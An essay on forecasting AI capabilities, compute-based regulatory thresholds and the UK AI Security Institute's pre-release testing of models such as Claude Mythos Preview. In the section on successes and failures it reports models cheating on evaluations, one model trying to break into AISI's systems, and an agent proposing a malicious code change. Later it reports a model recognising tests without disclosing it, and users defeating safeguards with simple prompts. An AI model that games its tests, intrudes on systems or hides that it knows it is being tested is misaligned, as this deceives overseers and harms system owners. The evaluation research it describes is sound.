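*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast benchmark scores. The network uses the accuracy a model has reached so far and its losses on individual tokens, which are kept separate on the grounds that averaging them hides useful information. The network's mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for a standard curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. Since it needs early scores, it is more useful for a model already in training than for one that is still being planned.

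### Agents and reinforcement learning

A more basic problem for forecasters of agent scores is that companies have mostly stopped publishing their training compute. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) found that release dates predict scores at least as well as compute does. They compared six methods on past results from 38 models. The best method used the release date to predict a general ability score, then used that score to predict each benchmark, with a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. The same method with compute in place of the date had an error of 10.5 points. Release dates may have done better because they can reflect better training methods as well as bigger budgets. However, the comparison included few leading models and no agent benchmarks.

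They then forecast agent scores for January 2026. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they predicted 54 per cent with simple tools and 87 per cent with the best available ones. The gap is wide because elicitation strongly affects scores. With the same training compute, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the problems with their simple tools and 62 per cent with the best public set-up. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the two forecasts were much closer, at 55 and 66 per cent. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because people had put much less work into eliciting hacking ability, so the higher figure may well have been too low.

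Reinforcement learning has since further weakened the link between loss and ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the perplexity of the company's models and proposed it as a shared measure for safety standards. Perplexity differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The loss of OpenAI's models was barely changing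 at the time.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The exact rate deserves some caution, because OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and Lourie and colleagues had found that the choice of test text can reverse which of two training sets looks better. Even an exact loss would not show what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Schaeffer and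 colleagues studied only models without that later stage, so forecasters today have to account for it as well as the problem they described.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

Several rules use training compute to decide which models need oversight. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give two examples: the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in the US AI Diffusion Framework, which the US government has since dropped. Schaeffer and colleagues say governments have an interest in predicting capabilities but draw no conclusion about compute thresholds, so Bradley's co-authorship of their paper is not evidence of his view on them.

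It seems reasonable to infer from their results that compute is a fair guide to which models deserve attention, but does not reliably show what any of them can do. A regulator cannot conclude that a model below 10²⁶ FLOP is unable to help with a cyberattack, since compute did not reliably predict even how well models answered school science questions. But she can expect models trained with far more compute to be more capable on the whole, as the results from Apple suggest. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues on other grounds for a compatible approach, in which regulators use compute to pick out potentially risky models for notification and testing, and the test results inform the choice of safeguards.

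Even as a filter, a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale and estimated that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same ability. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below the EU's threshold. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter replied there that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

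Researchers disagree about whether to raise or lower the compute threshold for regulating models. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI argues that regulators will have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Raising the threshold saves regulators work but lets developers who train more efficiently avoid regulation. Anthropic's proposal would limit the number of regulated models by covering only large developers, but a small company with an efficient training method would then avoid regulation.

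## What governments can learn by testing models before release

Training compute can help a government choose which models to examine, but someone still has to find out what those models can do. AISI was working out how to do this while Bradley was there, with a small staff and no power to make companies take part. Its chair, Hogarth (2024), reported in *AI Safety Institute* that it had 23 technical researchers in February 2024, and it had more than 30 by the time of its *Fourth progress report* that May.

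### AISI's method in 2024

The institute could not test every model that companies released. According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it chose models by estimated risk, using training compute and expected availability as rough guides. It tested whether they could help people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks, have harmful effects on society, or act without supervision. It also tested safeguards, the measures developers add to stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

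The cheapest tests were automated sets of questions. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, models' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, experts use a model to see what help they can get from it and whether they can break its safeguards. A human uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a task with many steps.

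Uplift studies come closest to measuring what a government wants to know, because a dangerous answer adds little risk if anyone can find it with a search engine. But they are slow, so AISI could not run them for every risk. In one early project, experts from the security firm Trail of Bits concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of hacking tasks. However, the experts relied on their own judgement and had no data on how novices did without a model.

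Bradley's 2024 conference talk was about agent evaluations. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published that October, the UK AI Security Institute described its extensive use of capture-the-flag challenges. In these, the agent has to get into a target computer system and find a hidden piece of text, so a program can score the result.

AISI also said that evaluators need a version of the model that is helpful but has no training to refuse, a way to switch other safeguards off, and permission to train the model further. Otherwise they may mistake a model's refusal to do something for an inability to do it. AISI wanted to talk to the company's own testers too. It also wanted companies to promise not to log its tests, since a company that kept the questions could train on them.

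Companies often want results quickly, so AISI was trying out three tiers of testing. The first is automated and takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If it suggests a worrying jump in ability, evaluators move to the second tier and spend another week or two on manual elicitation and some red-teaming. The third tier takes several weeks and can include an uplift study. AISI staff write their methods and a draft report before they receive the model, which saves time and makes it harder to fit the conclusions to the results.

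The first tier is the weak point, because a dangerous model that scores poorly there never reaches the more careful tests. AISI listed this as an open question. It also considered the science not mature enough for certification, so it did not aim to declare any model "safe", and it left release decisions to the companies.

### Successes and failures

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a certain kind of system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. An evaluator tries 20 times. The chance that every attempt fails is

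0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

She therefore has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no success at all. An attacker who tries 50 times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

After 20 failures, the evaluator can rule out only success rates above about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. She would need 59 failures in a row to rule out 5 per cent, and 299 to rule out 1 per cent. But a single real success proves that the model can do the task.

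How much this matters depends on the attack. Someone breaking into a network knows when an attempt has worked. A novice with 50 sets of instructions for growing a pathogen may not know which one is right, so a 5 per cent success rate is much less useful to him. Failed break-ins may also alert the defenders long before the fiftieth attempt.

Evaluators can learn more from a model's failures by giving credit for partial progress. AISI recommended this in 2024 so that officials could see a model getting close to a dangerous ability before the model acquired it.

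Governments can also read transcripts of a model's attempts, which can reveal failures that don't prove it lacked the skill. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, or ten attempts per model at each task. One model refused in 10 per cent of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30 per cent. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and two used their tools in fewer than half of their turns, despite instructions to use one every time. Software bugs can also make a task impossible.

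Correcting for attempts blocked by a filter can change a model's score substantially. If a model solves 20 per cent of all its attempts and the filter blocks 30 per cent, its success rate on the rest is 0.20/0.70, or about 29 per cent. That is a fair estimate of its underlying ability only if the blocked tasks were about as hard as the others.

Evaluators also need to check a model's successes. Every model tested in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the testing software. Asking the models about cheating did not reliably reveal it, so AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. In another incident, AISI stopped its evaluations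 after an agent proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project.

### Elicitation and the size of the budget

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, is a checklist for elicitation. Researchers can improve prompts, add tools, take the best of several attempts, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. AISI cites research finding that such techniques can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

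Under the checklist, researchers must set a baseline, run a small pilot and fix obvious breakdowns before drawing conclusions. They must also record techniques that failed, so that colleagues do not repeat them. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if researchers tune their prompts on the tasks used for the final score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from an international network, also gives outside evaluators advice on elicitation.

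How much elicitation a test needs depends on whom the government is worried about. A test for the danger from amateurs should use the prompts amateurs would write, while one for the danger from a foreign intelligence service should assume skilled programmers and plenty of computing power. AISI admitted in 2024 that it was far from finding the most that such an attacker could get a model to do.

Test results depend heavily on how much computing power a model can use. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests, run with the security company Irregular, that let models use far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled, and newer models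 gained more than older ones.

AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. With the smaller budget, an evaluator who makes 20 attempts has a 36 per cent chance of missing the ability. With the larger budget, that chance is below 0.1 per cent. More attempts cannot always make up for a small budget, because some tasks take many tokens to complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed a simulated attack called "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens.

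Ordinary criminals can afford these budgets. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so 50 attempts would cost around $500. For a government, the expense comes from repeatedly testing many models on many tasks.

The later research also found gains in software engineering and mathematics, but not on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. Bradley says training works so well in some domains because checking is easy there, and easy checking seems to help during a test for much the same reason. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats them as a lower bound. That makes a low score much less reassuring, but a government can see from the curve whether a bigger test would be worth the money.

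### What a test before release misses

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, show how quickly a result can go out of date. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that an early version of the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete "Cooling Tower", an attack on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. AISI could therefore learn little from this failure about the model's skill with industrial equipment.

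In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The first improvement could be luck, since two equally able versions would differ by three or more successes out of ten about a quarter of the time. The second is better evidence, because a model with a 30 per cent chance of completing "Cooling Tower" would fail ten times in a row only 3 per cent of the time. If the early version also had ten attempts, it was probably worse.

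Only one of the two Mythos Preview versions could complete "Cooling Tower", even though they had the same name. Such differences are a problem for an idea AISI was considering in 2024, which was to gain time by doing most of its testing on "proxy" models that would be available earlier and be similar enough to the final product. A government that tests an early version should at least repeat its most important tests on the version the company ships, and again after major updates.

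Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further, add tools or remove its refusals, and the developer can't control these changes or take the model back. An evaluator can imitate some of them by fine-tuning the model, but she can't try every method that people will invent over the following years. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on its narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. A test of a leading closed model may therefore give a government only about four months' warning before similar abilities are available without the same safeguards.

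Tests also differ from real use. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

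### What officials should do with a result

The least demanding use of a test is to inform officials. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's research director and then its chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that technical work there often influences policy. In his first days, colleagues asked him to check the wording of the safety commitments for the 2024 Seoul summit, and he says several governments took up the Mythos results. He says much of the influence is behind the scenes, so outsiders can't tell how often a test changed a decision. He also has a reason to present AISI favorably, since he uses the same post to recruit for it.

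His account does support Bradley on state capacity, the subject of Bradley's January 2025 interview with The Entrepreneurs Network. Bradley told CEPA that AISI succeeded partly because it had freedom to operate. Ududec described AISI in 2024 as "a research startup within the government". Irving found that government friction decreased over time because good results earned the team more freedom. All three worked at AISI, so their accounts are not fully independent, but they saw up close what slowed the work down.

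When a model succeeds at a dangerous task in testing, the developer can also respond with safeguards, such as stronger filters or a release limited to trusted users. This makes sense because a success is more reliable evidence than a failure, and the developer can loosen the restrictions later. The safeguards need testing too. In AISI's early work with the company Faculty AI, users got past a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours.

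Blocking a release requires much more evidence. Officials would need to know that the model adds danger beyond what people can already get elsewhere and that no available safeguard would contain it, and a capture-the-flag score can't establish either. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to an official announcement reproduced in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. The White House had considered mandatory pre-release reviews but seemed to have backed away. The post argues that companies accept voluntary tests partly because they don't expect the government to delay a reasonable release. It also quotes Jessica Tillipman, who doubts that a company with no interest in federal contracts would agree to such terms.

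Bradley proposes that labs report the speed of automated research to the White House science office. This would only inform officials. In *Glimpses of AI Progress*, he expects automated research to widen the gap between labs that are only about six months apart, leaving governments less time to react to new abilities. He does not say which statistics the labs should report or what the office should do with them.

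A lab could report that AI writes nearly all of its code, but that statistic might not show how much AI speeds up research. Bradley argues that most research teams have too little computing power to test all their good ideas. If so, faster coding might give only a one-time boost. A more useful report would cover how much sooner the lab gets research results and whether people or models choose the experiments.

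The Institute for Progress (IFP), which published Bradley's *The Great Refactor*, has gone further, although its proposals are not evidence of his views. IFP (2025) asked for the government to be able to evaluate models quickly for national security. In August 2026, IFP proposed that companies publish information about automated research, that Congress legislate for transparency and incident reporting, and that CAISI receive at least $84 million a year. The blog post on CAISI's agreements describes CAISI as a $15 million pilot programme.

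IFP also wants thresholds for automated research that is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety work or into applying existing AI. Companies might be franker in Bradley's private reports than in public ones, since competitors would not see them. Publishing the figures would let outsiders check them, which helps when the evidence conflicts. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

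### Testing capacity and thresholds

Dean Ball argues for a government testing body without regulatory powers in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. He wrote it in early 2025, after a White House memo threatened the jobs of nearly everyone at the institute, CAISI's predecessor. Ball is wary of heavy AI regulation, but he thinks governments obviously need to understand whether a new model could help someone cause a catastrophe. The institute already had the staff and agreements with the labs, so closing it and rebuilding that capacity elsewhere would waste time.

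He also thinks evaluations would be useful in ordinary business. A hospital that wants AI to update health records may find that the rules require it to do a good job and write a report, but don't define a good job. Ball wants the institute to publish tools and guidelines so that others can build tests for such work and regulators can then write more specific rules. A reader replied that the institute would do better to focus more narrowly and leave most industries to their existing regulators.

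Of the two arguments for a central institute, Ball's argument about catastrophic risks is more convincing. Few hospitals or private testers have classified knowledge of weapons, and companies have an interest in favourable results. Tests of office work, however, need local knowledge. Epoch's tests on its own work suggest that a hospital should run trials with its own records system rather than rely on general scores, though it could use shared software for these trials.

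Clearer rules require measurable thresholds, and critics can reasonably object that governments and companies are writing thresholds before the measurements exist. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney warns that it is surprisingly hard to know which technical red lines would be worth enforcing today. A few years ago, he writes, AI safety researchers agreed that models should be trained on alignment research, but the emerging view is that this material can teach models to evade the protections it describes.

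In 2024, AISI planned to work backwards from harm. Researchers would map how an attack might happen, identify the abilities that would remove an obstacle for the attacker, and decide in advance which test results would cross the threshold. This is a sensible order, but AISI had only begun the work, and its later findings on token budgets show how easily a test result can mislead. A rule based on whether a model can complete "The Last Ones" would have flagged no models at 10 million tokens, but would have flagged Mythos Preview at 100 million.

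The objection is strongest against a permanent score in law that automatically blocks a release. It is much weaker against a provisional threshold that leads to more testing or tighter safeguards, provided the rule specifies the model version, the budget and the number of attempts. Waiting for settled measurements is also risky. According to Reed's summary of a 2026 interview, Irving said governments should intervene now, or preferably earlier. If open-weight models really follow the leading closed ones by about four months in cyber ability, officials who start to discuss a threshold only after a model has crossed it will have little time to agree on one.
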